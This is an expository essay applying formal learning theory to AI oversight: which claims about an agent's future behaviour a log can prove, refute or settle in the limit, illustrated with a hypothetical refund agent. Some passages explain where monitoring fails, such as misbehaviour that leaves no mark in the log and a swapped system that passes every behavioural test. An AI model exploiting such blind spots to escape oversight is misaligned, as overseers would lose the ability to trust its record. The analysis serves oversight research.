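# Reliability in the Limit and What Overseers Can Know About Unverifiable AI Claims

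## What it means for an overseer to settle a claim

Reliability in the limit is a standard for judging methods of inquiry. A method meets it if, however the evidence turns out, the method makes only finitely many mistakes and then stays with the truth, even though nobody may be able to tell that it has made its last mistake. The philosopher Hilary Putnam and the cognitive scientist E. Mark Gold developed the idea independently in the 1960s, as Schulte (2005) recounts in *Logically Reliable Inductive Inference*. It grew into formal learning theory, the mathematical study of how to get from observations to correct conclusions. The idea is useful in AI oversight because people who answer for an AI system have evidence only up to the present but want to know about an open-ended future, for example whether the system will ever leak a password.

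An overseer is a person, institution or program that must decide whether to accept a claim made about an AI system or by it. In a hypothetical example, an overseer is in charge of an AI agent that handles refunds for a shop. After each run, the log gains a line marked "clean" if the agent behaved as it should or "incident" if it misbehaved. This morning the log has 39 lines, all marked "clean".

Real logs contain more information than this, but they also have more flaws. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes logs that record every tool call, a risk score from a second model and the outcome, but only in the fields that the log's designer chose to keep. The marks can also be wrong. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) states that its checker for agent runs can reject supported claims and accept unsupported ones because it is itself a model. We assume for now that every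 mark is correct, because the difficulty with claims about the future remains even then and is easier to see without these errors.

The *evidence stream* is the infinite sequence of marks the log would contain if it ran forever. At any time, the overseer has seen only a finite beginning of it. A *world* is one complete evidence stream that the overseer considers possible. *Background assumptions* are what the overseer takes for granted, and they determine which worlds are possible. An overseer who assumes nothing must allow every infinite sequence of clean runs and incidents. *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability* (Genin and Kelly, 2017) uses the same kind of model, with infinite sequences of two symbols, and treats a claim as the set of worlds in which it is true.

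A *method* is a rule that gives a verdict after every finite beginning of the stream. Schulte's definition allows "no guess yet" as a verdict and leaves open whether a verdict is a firm belief, a working assumption or something weaker. A method covers every log the overseer might come to see, including the many that will never exist. Judging a method therefore means judging a whole plan for responding to evidence, so a single lucky verdict counts for little.

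### Proof and disproof

A claim is *decidable* if, at some finite point, the evidence proves it when it is true or disproves it when it is false. For example, "run 40 was clean" is decidable because the overseer knows whether it is true as soon as line 40 arrives.

The log can prove the claim "There will be an incident" but can never disprove it. If the claim is true, a first incident occurs at some run, perhaps run 41 or run 900,000, and the line for that run proves it. If it is false, the log stays clean forever, but a later incident always remains possible as far as the log shows. Claims of this kind are *verifiable*, meaning that if they are true, they are proved at some finite point. "There will never be an incident" is instead *refutable*, meaning that if it is false, it is disproved at some finite point. One line recording an incident disproves it, but no run of clean lines proves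 it. Genin and Kelly give the example of a computation by an unknown program. Someone who watches it can verify that it halts, but cannot verify that it will run forever.

A claim is verifiable exactly when its negation is refutable. Suppose a claim is verifiable, and consider any world in which its negation is false. The claim is true in that world, so some finite beginning of the evidence proves it. That same evidence disproves the negation, so the negation is refutable. The converse follows by the same steps. An overseer who knows whether a claim is verifiable or refutable can therefore classify its negation as well.

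Software engineers arrived at the same distinctions because they have to monitor programs that are not supposed to stop. They use the term "safety property" for a requirement that something bad never happens, which a finite record can refute, and "guarantee property" for one that a finite record can confirm. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, study a logic in which a monitor returns "true", "false" or a question mark, which means that the property could still turn out either true or false. For some properties the monitor can never return anything but a question mark. Their example is the requirement that every request eventually receive an acknowledgement. After any finite record, a new request might come that never receives one, or every request might eventually receive one.

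The claim that the refund agent's incidents will one day stop for good is also of this sort. No finite log can verify or refute it, because any such log, however good or bad, could be followed by nothing but clean runs or nothing but incidents. Developers mean something close to this claim when they announce that a new version has stopped making things up.

### What the overseer takes for granted

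Whether one of these labels fits a claim depends on which worlds the overseer has left open. Suppose the shop has a contract that retires the agent after run 1,000. "There will never be an incident" is then decidable, because the overseer will know the answer by line 1,000 of the log at the latest. A finite horizon also helps when the verifier examines the agent itself rather than a log of its behaviour. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent will ever violate corrigibility, roughly its openness to human correction. But an efficient check exists if the verifier looks only a fixed number of steps ahead.

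Even without limiting the number of runs, an assumption can let an overseer prove a claim about infinitely many future runs from a single log entry. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the colour "grue", which applies to emeralds that are green if someone examines them before a certain date and blue otherwise. A similar agent would behave well until some run and misbehave at every run from then on. If the overseer assumes that the agent is either always clean or of this kind, with the turning point unknown, then a first incident at run 60 proves that every later run will be an incident too, because no other possibility allowed by the assumption fits the log.

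If the overseer instead accepts that an agent might slip once and recover, the same line 60 proves only that run 60 went badly. The log has not changed, so the extra certainty in the first case came entirely from the assumption. A clean run 61 would show that the first assumption was wrong, but other false assumptions are harder to detect. An overseer who assumes that every fault appears within the first hundred runs will consider the agent proved safe at line 100 and may stop looking. When someone reports that evidence has proved an open-ended claim about an AI system, the assumptions deserve at least as much scrutiny as the evidence.

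### Settling a claim in the limit

An overseer who keeps watching indefinitely can never prove that there will never be an incident, but may still have a reliable way to judge the claim. An overseer can *settle a claim in the limit* if some method, in every possible world, gives only finitely many wrong verdicts and then stays with the right one, perhaps without anyone knowing when it has reached that point. When the task is to choose the right hypothesis from a list, the same standard is called *identification in the limit*.

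One method for the refund agent is to trust it until the first incident. While the log is clean, the overseer's verdict is that there will never be an incident. At the first incident, the overseer permanently changes the verdict to say that this claim was false. If the log stays clean forever, every verdict is right. If the first incident comes at run *n*, the *n* − 1 earlier verdicts are wrong and every verdict from run *n* onward is right. Either way, the number of wrong verdicts is finite, so the method settles the claim in the limit.

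It also needs at most one *mind change*, a point at which a method drops one verdict for another. It can still make many mistakes before that change. If the first incident comes at run 900,000, the overseer has given 899,999 wrong verdicts in a row before its one mind change, and the guarantee allows this. The guarantee also doesn't limit how much damage run 900,000 does.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) works through the field's standard example, which has the same structure. An ornithologist examines one raven after another to find out whether all ravens are black. A bold ornithologist says yes until a raven of another colour turns up. A sceptical one says nothing until then, because the next bird could always be white. The sceptic never makes a mistake, but if all ravens are black, the sceptic never answers the question. Similarly, an overseer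 who withholds judgment on the agent for as long as the log is clean is never wrong, but if the agent deserves trust, the overseer never concludes that it does.

William James described this trade-off in *The Will to Believe* (1896), a lecture on religious faith. He distinguished the duty to believe truth from the duty to shun error, and insisted that they are separate and can conflict. The silent overseer puts shunning error first, while the trusting overseer accepts a risk of error in order to have the truth at all. Learning theorists have borrowed another remark from the lecture, that "no bell in us tolls" to announce for certain that we have the truth. James meant that people can reach the truth without being able to know infallibly that they have.

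An agent's log can never confirm that an overseer is right to trust the agent, and this is a matter of logic rather than psychology. If no incident ever occurs, an overseer who trusts the agent from the first day is right every day, but no number of log entries proves it. A single incident, however, is enough to show that the trust was misplaced. An overseer can therefore be certain that the method will end up with the right verdict, yet never be certain that a current verdict of trust is correct.

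This kind of reliability extends beyond refutable claims. *Computational Epistemology*, an overview from Carnegie Mellon University, points out that an inquirer can converge to the right answer on some questions that are neither verifiable nor refutable. For other questions, convergence is impossible, and a theorem in learning theory specifies exactly which questions allow it, given the background assumptions.

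### Three senses of "unverifiable"

People call a claim about AI unverifiable for quite different reasons, and the remedies have little in common.

People who call a claim unverifiable often mean that nobody can check it today. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives an example of evidence that falls short at a given time. If we know only that someone spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each, we can rule out six oranges, but we can't tell whether they bought one orange and eight apples or two oranges and six apples until we look in the bag. Much of what an AI system produces is similar. If the refund agent rewrites the shop's accounting software and reports that the new code computes every past refund correctly, the claim is decidable, but the overseer may lack the time or skill to decide it. Researchers call the general problem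 of supervising systems whose abilities approach or exceed those of their supervisors scalable oversight. *FormalJudge* (2026) proposes breaking an agent's record into small facts and passing them to solvers that check logical formulas mechanically. The method's weak point is that no general procedure can translate ordinary requirements into formulas. Still, progress is possible, and checking some claims that are now out of reach may become routine.

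Better checking cannot help an overseer prove a claim that no finite evidence could prove, such as "There will never be an incident." A perfect checker would make every mark in the log trustworthy, but the running example already assumes this, and an incident could still follow any number of clean runs. The overseer has to add an assumption, such as a retirement date, or accept a standard of success that does not require proof.

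The worst case is a claim that no amount of the available kind of evidence could distinguish from its rivals. Zhao and colleagues give a small example in which a log records whether harm occurred during an episode but not when. The overseer wants to know whether stopping the agent midway would have prevented the harm. The log is the same whether the harm came before or after the stopping point, so a thousand more episodes recorded in the same way would not answer the question. In their own test, the researchers could not use a log of 7,200 episodes to decide on either of two proposed changes to an agent's safety controls. Under the new rules the agent would have continued acting after refusals, and the log contained no refusals. They could decide on both changes when they restarted selected episodes from saved states.

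Swapping one AI system for another creates the same problem. *Governable Individuals* (2026) argues that behavioural testing cannot reveal the swap if the replacement gives identical answers on every test the overseer runs. The paper bases claims about a system's identity on cryptographic commitments and signatures, and keeps behavioural tests to flag possible swaps.

No method can settle a claim of this sort, even in the limit. The claim can be true in one situation and false in another that produces the same evidence stream. Any method gives the same verdicts in both situations, so it must end up wrong in at least one. As defined above, the two situations are the same world, because a world is a complete evidence stream. In the running example, "trust until the first incident" therefore settles only whether an incident will ever appear in the *log*. It cannot detect misbehaviour that leaves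 no mark there.

Whether two possibilities are indistinguishable again depends on the kind of evidence available and the assumptions made. The philosopher Clark Glymour argued that no amount of data on stimuli and responses could distinguish between some possible designs of the human mind. Jeffrey Bub replied that a complete behavioural record does determine the design under certain restrictive assumptions about how the mind's parts connect. An overseer facing an opaque model likewise has two options, to obtain another kind of evidence or to make stronger assumptions.

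When evidence can distinguish the rival worlds but no finite amount of it can prove the claim, there are three views on what an overseer should demand instead of proof. Formal learning theorists want a method that reaches the truth in every possible world, and they compare such methods by how many times each one's answer may have to change. Bayesian convergence theorists have the overseer assign initial probabilities and revise them as the log grows. They promise that, with probability one, these probabilities will converge to the truth and those of suitably matched observers will converge with each other. On the third view, long-run convergence is no use to an overseer who must decide by a deadline, and the only guarantee worth having is that the chance of error will be below a stated figure after a stated number of observations.

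## The case for reliability in the limit

Formal learning theorists judge a method by whether it reaches the truth in every possible world that hasn't been ruled out. Following accepted rules of rational inference doesn't count in a method's favor by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as means-ends analysis. The overseer names a question and a goal, and the theorist works out which methods achieve the goal.

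Suppose again that the refund agent either behaves well forever or becomes permanently bad at some unknown run. A trusting overseer predicts permanent good behaviour until the first incident. A suspicious overseer predicts, after every clean run, that the trouble will start with the next one. If the agent turns bad at run 60, both overseers have the right answer from then on. If it never does, the trusting overseer is right from the start, but the suspicious one never is. So only the trusting method reaches the truth in every possible world being considered. The Encyclopedia makes this comparison with green and grue emeralds, without assuming that grue is less natural or less probable than green. For some other sets of possible worlds, the same analysis favours predicting grue.

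The idea that inquiry could settle on the truth without certainty is older than the theory. Kelly and Schulte (1995), in *The Computable Testability of Theories Making Uncomputable Predictions*, trace it to the philosophers Charles Sanders Peirce and Hans Reichenbach. Reichenbach thought that all inductive inference comes down to estimating how often things happen. He defended projecting the observed frequency on the ground that it must approach the long-run frequency, if there is one. In 1963 Putnam used convergence to the truth as a standard for criticising Rudolf Carnap's theory of confirmation. Two years later, Gold and Putnam published papers back to back in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*. Putnam's was about mathematics. He asked which questions a computing procedure can answer if it may revise its answer a finite number of times, but he saw that the same standard suits learning from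 observation. Gold applied it to the learning of languages in 1967.

In the 1990s Clark Glymour, Kevin Kelly and Oliver Schulte developed the theory as a philosophy of science. *Means-Ends Epistemology* presents guaranteed convergence as a precise form of Peirce's hope that inquiry will settle on the truth as evidence accumulates. Kelly borrows an attitude from computer science to defend this standard. He says most philosophers see the uncertainty of induction as a sceptical argument they have to defeat, while computer scientists are content to justify a procedure by proving that "no other method could do better". An overseer who trusts the agent today may have to reverse that verdict tomorrow, but every method guaranteed to find the truth carries the same risk. Proofs of what no method can do are therefore part of the case for methods that are reliable in the limit.

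### The adversary argument

The most important of these proofs uses an imagined adversary. *Epistemology, Reliable Inquiry and Topology* (Schulte and Juhl, 1996) applies it to the claim that there are only finitely many kinds of elementary particle, with physicists reporting each year whether they have found a new kind. The proof works equally well for the claim that the refund agent will have only finitely many incidents, which means that its incidents will eventually stop for good.

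Suppose someone proposes a method for settling this claim, and the overseer assumes nothing about the agent. The adversary knows the method and writes the log line by line, recording only clean runs until the method outputs yes. If it never outputs yes, the clean runs never end, so the log contains no incidents and the method has failed to confirm a true claim.

If the method outputs yes, the adversary switches to incidents and continues until the method outputs no. If the output never changes to no, the incidents go on forever, so the claim is false and the method has again failed to identify it as false.

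If the method does answer no, the adversary returns to clean runs, and the cycle repeats. A method that switches its answer each time never settles, and because the log then contains infinitely many incidents, every yes was a mistake. Every method therefore fails in at least one possible world.

For example, suppose the overseer declares the problem over whenever the last 100 runs were all clean, and otherwise says it isn't over. The adversary supplies 100 clean runs, waits for the declaration, adds one incident and repeats. The agent then misbehaves on every 101st run, and the overseer is wrong once in every cycle. Raising the threshold to 10,000 runs only makes the incidents rarer. If the overseer instead requires a longer clean stretch after each wrong declaration, the adversary spaces the incidents further and further apart.

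The argument does not require such an adversary to exist. It shows how to construct, for any given method, a world in which that method fails, and an overseer who has assumed nothing cannot rule out that world. The argument also does not depend on computing power, so a more intelligent overseer cannot escape it. No method can therefore settle, from the log alone, whether a model has permanently stopped making things up.

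### What an overseer can still achieve

The overseer can still meet a weaker goal, which is to converge to yes exactly when the claim that incidents will eventually stop is true. The overseer can do this by answering yes after every clean run and no after every incident. If the incidents stop, every answer after the last one is yes. If they never stop, the overseer answers no infinitely often and so never settles on yes.

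Kelly and Schulte call such a claim *verifiable in the limit*. The method is guaranteed to settle on yes if the claim is true. If the claim is false, the method may settle on no or alternate between yes and no forever, and either counts as success. An overseer who has just answered yes for the thousandth time may never have to change that answer, or another incident may be coming. In *Identification through Inductive Verification*, Gierasimczuk concludes that the inquirer must always stay alert.

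Conversely, a claim is *refutable in the limit* if some method converges to no exactly when the claim is false. One example is the requirement that every request eventually receive an acknowledgement. The overseer tracks the oldest unanswered request, answering yes whenever that request is acknowledged or nothing is waiting, and no otherwise. If some request is never acknowledged, it eventually becomes the oldest one waiting and stays there, so the answers settle on no. If every request is acknowledged, the overseer keeps returning to yes. Even this one-sided guarantee is better than a monitor that can only return a question mark.

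### Which claims a method can settle

Learning theorists have a general test for telling the two situations apart. It applies to any list of hypotheses, finite or infinite, of which exactly one is true in each possible world. A method can identify the true one in the limit if and only if each hypothesis is a countable disjunction of refutable hypotheses, meaning a statement of the form "R₁ or R₂ or R₃ …" whose parts can be numbered with whole numbers. For a single claim, the list is the claim and its negation, and both must pass.

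To see why passing the test is enough, suppose the claim is equivalent to "R₁ or R₂ or …" and its negation to "S₁ or S₂ or …", where every R and S is refutable. The overseer puts them all in one list, R₁, S₁, R₂, S₂, …, and always bets on the first entry that the log has not yet refuted. The verdict is yes if that entry is an R and no if it is an S. In any world, some entry on the list is true. Only finitely many entries come before the first true one, and they are all false and refutable, so the log eventually refutes them all. From then on the overseer bets on that true entry, so the verdict is right and never changes.

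The converse also holds. Suppose some method settles the claim, and let Rₙ be the statement "from run *n* onward, this method always answers yes". Each Rₙ is refutable, because a single other answer from run *n* onward disproves it. The claim is true exactly when at least one Rₙ is true, so it is a disjunction of refutable statements. The same reasoning with "no" in place of "yes" shows that its negation is too.

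"There will be only finitely many incidents" passes its half of the test because it is equivalent to "there will be no incidents, or at most one, or at most two, …", and each part is refutable. For example, a fourth incident disproves "at most three". Verifiability in the limit requires only this half. The negation, "there will be infinitely many incidents", cannot be broken into refutable parts this way. If it could, the overseer could use the betting method to settle the claim, which the adversary argument shows is impossible.

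Karl Popper held that a scientific hypothesis must be open to contradiction by observation. The theorem relaxes this requirement. The original claim need not be refutable, provided the overseer can work with stronger versions of it that are. For example, an overseer who cannot test "the incidents will stop" can test "there will be no incident after run 500" and, if an incident occurs after that run, move on to a version with a later cutoff.

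*On the Solvability of Inductive Problems* (Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets, 2016) proved a version that covers more kinds of evidence. It uses claims that combine a verifiable part with a refutable part, for which Genin and Kelly coined the term "verirefutable". For example, "there will be exactly two incidents" combines "at least two", which is verifiable, with "at most two", which is refutable. Once the verifiable part has come true, the claim behaves like a refutable one. A method can identify the true hypothesis if and only if the list is countable and each hypothesis is a countable disjunction of verirefutable claims. These claims can always be chosen so that no two are true together.

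The difference doesn't show in a dated log, but it does when evidence is poorer. Suppose auditors search a model for hidden faults and can report only "at least one", "at least two" and so on, without dates. "Exactly two faults" is then not refutable, because if the model has only one fault, no report will ever contradict the claim. It isn't a disjunction of refutable claims either, since any refutable claim that is true of a model with two faults is also true of a model with one. But it is verirefutable, and an auditor who always answers with the number found so far will settle on the right number if that number is finite. If the model has infinitely many faults, this method fails. Baltag and colleagues give an example with the same structure, which shows that when infinitely many faults are possible, every other method also fails in at least one case.

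### What an added assumption buys

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which the adversary seems to win but doesn't. An ornithologist wants to know whether all but finitely many swans are white or all but finitely many are black, and assumes that one of the two is true. No finite sample contradicts either hypothesis. After 100 white swans and 50 black ones, either group could be the exceptions. An ornithologist who keeps a first guess until the evidence contradicts it will keep it forever, because every swan of the wrong colour can be counted as another exception.

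A more flexible rule works. The ornithologist starts with either hypothesis and switches only when more than 70% of all swans seen so far are the other colour. If all but finitely many swans are white, the share of white swans among those seen approaches 100%, so the ornithologist eventually settles on the white hypothesis and never switches again.

In the running example, the overseer would assume that the agent eventually settles into one habit, so that either all but finitely many runs are clean or all but finitely many are incidents. The claim that there will be only finitely many incidents is then one of two hypotheses, as in the swan problem, and an overseer can settle it in the limit. Suppose the agent begins with 40 incidents and is clean from then on. An overseer who starts from the pessimistic hypothesis and uses the 70% rule switches at the 94th clean run, when the clean share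 first passes 70%. An overseer who goes by the latest run switches at the first clean one. Both methods are reliable, but the second, though quicker here, would also reverse the verdict after every isolated slip.

The adversary loses in this setting because its strategy requires switching between clean runs and incidents forever, and the assumption rules out every world where that happens. But the assumption is strong, and an overseer might prefer a weaker one about how faults recur.

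One possible assumption is that if the incidents never stop, there is a bound on how many runs the agent can go without one, although nobody knows the bound. The overseer can then answer yes whenever the current clean stretch is longer than every earlier one, and no otherwise. If the incidents stop, the current stretch eventually becomes the longest, and the answer stays yes. If they continue, the agent at some point reaches its longest clean stretch, no later stretch exceeds it, and the answer stays no. If the overseer knows that the bound is 1,000 runs, more than 1,000 clean runs in a row prove that the incidents are over. The same claim is therefore verifiable in the limit with no assumption, settled in the limit with an unknown bound, and verifiable outright with a known bound.

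### Reliable methods and rules of good reasoning

Putting reliability first would matter little if every sensible rule of reasoning led to the truth anyway. One well-known family of rules is AGM belief revision, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. An AGM reasoner ranks the possible worlds by plausibility, discards those that the evidence rules out and believes whatever holds in all the remaining worlds that are plausible enough. Baltag and colleagues found that if some method can settle a question in the limit, an AGM reasoner with a suitable ranking can too.

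The result has two drawbacks. The reasoner may have to rank the answers to a finer question than the one at issue, and the ranking may have no most plausible world, only an endless series of ever more plausible ones. In the second case, the reasoner's beliefs can be inconsistent when taken all together, even though any finite number of them are consistent.

Requiring overseers that are computer programs to reject a hypothesis as soon as the evidence contradicts it can limit what they are able to settle, even though the rule seems harmless. Schulte and Juhl report that there is a hypothesis which some program can refute, meaning that the program eventually declares it false if and only if it is false, but which no program that obeys the rule can settle even in the limit.

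The hypotheses behind this result predict every observation in advance, but no program can compute the predictions. Suppose a program that always rejected a hypothesis at the first contradiction could settle on yes while the predictions kept coming true. Someone could then feed it each possible next observation in turn and see which one did not make it reject the hypothesis. That observation would be the next prediction, so the predictions would be computable. The successful program rejects a false hypothesis eventually, but not always at the first contradiction. Kelly and Schulte show that a program can test such a theory without being able to compute its predictions only when infinitely many observations are possible at each step. This cannot happen with a log that has only two marks, but it could happen with one that records text of any length. A learning theorist concludes that the rule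 should give way when it conflicts with finding the truth.

### Open sets, closed sets and long-run rates

The classification of claims matches a piece of established mathematics. If several claims are verifiable, so is the claim that at least one of them is true, even when there are infinitely many. For example, "run 1 is an incident, or run 2 is, or run 3 is, …" means that there will be an incident. The claim that they are all true is verifiable when there are finitely many, because the overseer can wait for the last proof to arrive. With infinitely many, the wait may never end. For example, "run 1 is clean, and run 2 is clean, and …" combines verifiable claims, but it means that there will never be an incident, which no finite log can prove.

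These are the rules that define the *open sets* in topology, the branch of mathematics that studies closeness and limits without needing distances. Verifiable claims are open sets of worlds, and their negations, the refutable claims, are *closed sets*. Two worlds are close if their logs agree for a long time before they differ. Schulte and Juhl call a world a limit point of a claim if the log in that world never refutes the claim. A closed set contains all its limit points, so a refutable claim is true in every world whose log never refutes it. "There will be an incident" is not closed, because an all-clean log never refutes it even though it is false in that world. Every world is a limit point of both "there will be only finitely many incidents" and its negation, so no log refutes either.

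The translation lets learning theorists use theorems that mathematicians proved for other purposes. According to one of them, if only finitely many marks are possible at each run and the overseer assumes nothing else, then every claim that is sure to be proved or disproved eventually has a deadline, a fixed run by which this must happen in every world. An additional assumption can remove the deadline. For example, an overseer who assumes that an incident will occur is sure to learn whether the first one falls on an even-numbered run, but cannot say by when.

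The *Borel hierarchy* sorts sets into levels of complexity, starting with open and closed sets, and Genin and Kelly match its lower levels to the kinds of success an inquirer can have. A rough way to find a claim's level is to write it in terms of single runs, or of finite beginnings of the log, and count how often it switches between "for every" and "there is". "Every run is clean" has a single "for every" and is refutable. "There is a run after which every run is clean" has one switch and is verifiable in the limit. "For every request there is an acknowledgement" also has one switch, in the other order, and is refutable in the limit. Gold and Putnam established the correspondence in 1965 for methods a computer can carry out.

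Claims about long-run rates are higher in the hierarchy. A long-run incident rate of 1% means that *for every* margin of error *there is* a run such that *for every* later run the agent's observed rate is within that margin of 1%. This claim switches twice between "for every" and "there is", and no rewording removes either switch. Ki and Linton (1994), in *Normal numbers and subsets of N with given densities*, proved that for any given long-run frequency, the set of sequences with that frequency is complete for the class Π⁰₃, which means that it is as complicated as any set in that class. They proved the same for the set of normal numbers, whose digits and blocks of digits all appear with the frequencies expected of a random sequence. Becher, Heiber and Slaman (2013), in *Normal Numbers and the Borel Hierarchy*, gave another proof of the result on normal numbers.

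Claiming a range for the rate instead of an exact value does not help an overseer. By Ki and Linton's theorem, "the rate converges to some figure between 0 and 1%" is at least as complicated as "the rate converges to exactly 1%". With no assumptions, neither claim is verifiable or refutable even in the limit. The overseer can still score the claim about the exact rate as 1 minus the distance between the observed rate and 1%. The score approaches 1 exactly when the claim is true, but no particular score confirms it. For example, if the rate stayed at 1.4%, the score would stay near 0.996 forever.

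An overseer can verify such a claim in the limit after either of two changes. One is to make a slightly different claim, that from some run onward the observed rate never again exceeds 1%. This claim has a single switch, and an overseer who answers yes whenever the observed rate is at or below 1% verifies it in the limit. The other is to assume more. Schulte and Juhl consider a coin whose long-run frequency of heads is known to be either 1/4 or 3/4. Choosing whichever figure is closer to the observed frequency settles the question in the limit, and the same method works for any finite number of candidate frequencies.

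### AI claims by class

The table applies the classification to eight claims about AI systems. In every row the overseer also assumes that the marks in the log are correct.

| Claim | Further assumption | Class | Best verdict an overseer can hope for |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rewritten accounting code computes every past refund correctly | The overseer can check each past refund | Decidable | Certainty either way |
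| The agent will misbehave at least once | None | Verifiable | Proof if true; if false, a "no" that stays provisional |
| The agent will never leak a password | Every leak appears in the log | Refutable | Disproof if false; if true, a "yes" that stays provisional |
| The model has stopped making things up, apart from finitely many lapses | Every falsehood appears in the log | Verifiable in the limit | A lasting "yes" if true; if false, perhaps endless wavering |
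| The same claim about the model | As above, and if lapses never stop, the gaps between them have some unknown limit | Settled in the limit | The right answer for good, at an unknown time |
| The agent will eventually answer every request | Log shows requests and answers | Refutable in the limit | A lasting "no" if false; if true, perhaps endless wavering |
| The agent's long-run error rate is 1% | None | Π⁰₃, beyond verification or refutation in the limit | A score that approaches 1 exactly when the claim is true |
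| The agent's long-run error rate is 1% | The rate is either 1% or 5% | Settled in the limit | The right answer for good, at an unknown time |

The results in the table depend heavily on the background assumptions in the second column, and Suppes (1998), in *Review of Kevin Kelly, The Logic of Reliable Inquiry*, saw a weakness in how Kelly treats them. Kelly takes an inquirer's assumptions as given and asks what is possible relative to them, so his theory leaves out the investigation of the assumptions themselves, which many scientists regard as an important part of their job. Suppes also replied on Kelly's behalf that another inquirer who does not share the assumptions can investigate them.

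The reply works better for some rows than for others. A second overseer can test the claim that "every leak appears in the log" by planting leaks and checking whether they appear. The assumption about gaps between lapses is harder to test, because any finite log is consistent with the assumption being true or false. So a reason to believe it has to come from knowledge of how the model works.

Suppes also doubted that success in *every* possible world is worth demanding. Suppes wrote that most statisticians regard a result that holds with probability one as about as close to certainty as the real world allows, and that Kelly's book offers no interesting scientific example in which the remaining worlds matter. This is a serious objection for a scientist with a well-tested model of chance, but an overseer of a new AI system may have no such model. To say that the worlds where a method fails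 have probability zero, the overseer would have to assign probabilities to whole futures of the system, and those probabilities are background assumptions that need a defence.

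## Counting changes of mind on the way to the truth

A method can settle a claim in the limit and still give absurd verdicts for as long as anyone will watch. Suppose an overseer insists throughout the first million clean runs that the refund agent will eventually misbehave, then trusts it until the first incident. This overseer makes finitely many mistakes in every possible world and ends with the right verdict. By that standard, the method is as good as trusting the agent from the first day, so the standard gives the overseer with 39 clean lines in the log no reason to prefer either method.

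In *The Problem of Induction*, Wesley Salmon called Reichenbach's defence of induction the most promising one available, but objected that it justified "too wide a variety of rules". Learning theorists face the same objection, as Kelly (2005) concedes in *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*. A method with a strange bias may reach the truth once enough data have outweighed the bias. Kelly says that crediting the bias with this success is like saying that a flat tyre helps you get to work because you can fix it.

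*Realism, rhetoric, and reliability* recounts Carnap's 1945 suggestion that reliability in science should mean something between being right in the short run and merely converging. Learning theorists get such a standard by asking for convergence with as few mind changes as possible. Kelly traces the counting of mind changes to Putnam's 1965 paper, and says that he and Schulte took it up as an answer to Salmon. *Compute Inclusion Depth of a Pattern* (Luo 2005) defines the mind-change bound as the number of changes a learner has to make in the worst case before converging to the correct answer. Withdrawing a verdict counts as a change, even if the overseer only retreats to "no opinion yet", but giving a verdict after silence does not, because the overseer withdraws nothing.

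This standard rules out the million-run pessimist. If the log stays clean, the pessimist must eventually switch to "there will never be an incident", and a later incident would force a switch back. The pessimist may therefore change their mind twice, while an overseer who trusts the agent from the start does so at most once. An overseer who wants to change their mind at most once can say "never" or "no opinion yet" while the log is clean, but cannot predict an incident.

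Kelly points out that the familiar idea of verification already involves counting changes of mind. A claim is verifiable if an inquirer who starts with "no" can be sure of reaching the truth with at most one change of mind, and refutable if the same holds for an inquirer who starts with "yes". This is Kelly's reply to some philosophers who object that changing one's mind is a practical nuisance with no bearing on knowledge. Kelly argues that anyone who thinks it matters whether the truth can be reached with at most one change has no good reason to ignore the difference between one change and two.

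### How many incidents, given at most three?

Suppose the overseer knows that the refund agent will have at most three incidents, perhaps because only three customer records can trigger its one fault, each only once. The overseer wants to know whether the total will be zero, one, two or three.

Learning theorists find the mind-change bound by repeatedly removing the answers that the log could prove. At the start, "exactly three" is the only such answer. A third incident would prove it, but the log can't prove a smaller number because another incident could always follow. Once they remove "exactly three" and treat it as impossible, a second incident would prove "exactly two", so they remove that answer next, and so on until no answers remain.

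| Simplicity rank | Answers still on the list | Answer the log could prove | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Zero, one, two, three | Three | A third incident |
| 1 | Zero, one, two | Two | A second incident |
| 2 | Zero, one | One | A first incident |
| 3 | Zero | Zero | None needed, as no other answer is left |

An answer's *simplicity rank* is the stage at which it leaves the list, and a higher rank means a simpler answer. The highest rank here is three, which is also the mind-change bound. An overseer who always answers with the number of incidents seen so far changes the verdict once per incident, so at most three times.

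An adversary can force any other reliable method to change its verdict at least three times. The adversary supplies clean runs until the method outputs "zero", which it must eventually do because the log might stay clean forever. The adversary then supplies one incident, followed by more clean runs until the method outputs "one". Repeating this step twice more makes the method output "two" and then "three".

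The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general theorem for lists of hypotheses like this one. A method can identify the true hypothesis with at most *n* mind changes if and only if the elimination procedure removes every hypothesis from the list and no hypothesis has a rank above *n*.

When an answer covers both easy and hard worlds, the procedure has to remove individual worlds instead of whole answers. At each stage, it treats the remaining worlds as the only possible ones and removes those in which the log would eventually prove the right answer. If the overseer asks only whether the number of incidents will be odd or even, there are two answers, but the bound is still three because each incident changes which answer is right. "Odd" here means at least one incident, minus the cases with two or more, plus the cases with three. Mathematicians call the classification of claims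 built by adding and subtracting verifiable claims the *difference hierarchy*. *Guessing, Mind-changing, and the Second Ambiguous Class* (2014) proves that if a claim is built from *n* verifiable claims in this hierarchy, someone can guess whether it is true with at most *n* mind changes.

Bounds of this kind also exist for much less artificial questions. The Encyclopedia describes a method for inferring the conservation laws of particle physics from observed reactions. With *n* known particles (around 200, most of them composite), the method needs at most *n* mind changes. *GenLimitLib* (2026), a formal library of results on language generation, contains a learner for *N* languages that changes its output at most *N* times.

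Calculating a bound can be difficult. Luo considered a learner who sees strings of 0s and 1s that fit a hidden pattern. If the learner currently guesses "0, then anything, then 1", it may change its guess up to four more times, because a chain of four steps, each to a wider pattern, leads to "any string at all". Luo conjectured a simple formula for the length of such chains, but could check the inequality behind it only for patterns of up to seven symbols.

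### The Ockham theorem

In the three-incident example, an overseer who wants the best possible bound can only answer with the number of incidents so far or "no opinion yet". Suppose the log is clean and the overseer guesses that there will be two incidents in all. The adversary continues with clean runs until the overseer changes the guess to zero, and then forces the usual three changes, for a total of four. Guessing fewer incidents than the log already shows is no better, because that guess is already false and the overseer will have to withdraw it.

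Kelly noticed an apparent loophole. An overseer who gives no verdict through the first two incidents avoids two changes of mind, and could then guess "three" and still stay within the bound of three. Kelly closes the loophole by judging efficiency from each moment onward, so changes avoided earlier don't make up for unnecessary ones later. After two incidents, a careful overseer faces at most one more change, while one who guesses "three" may have to go back to "two" and then return to "three".

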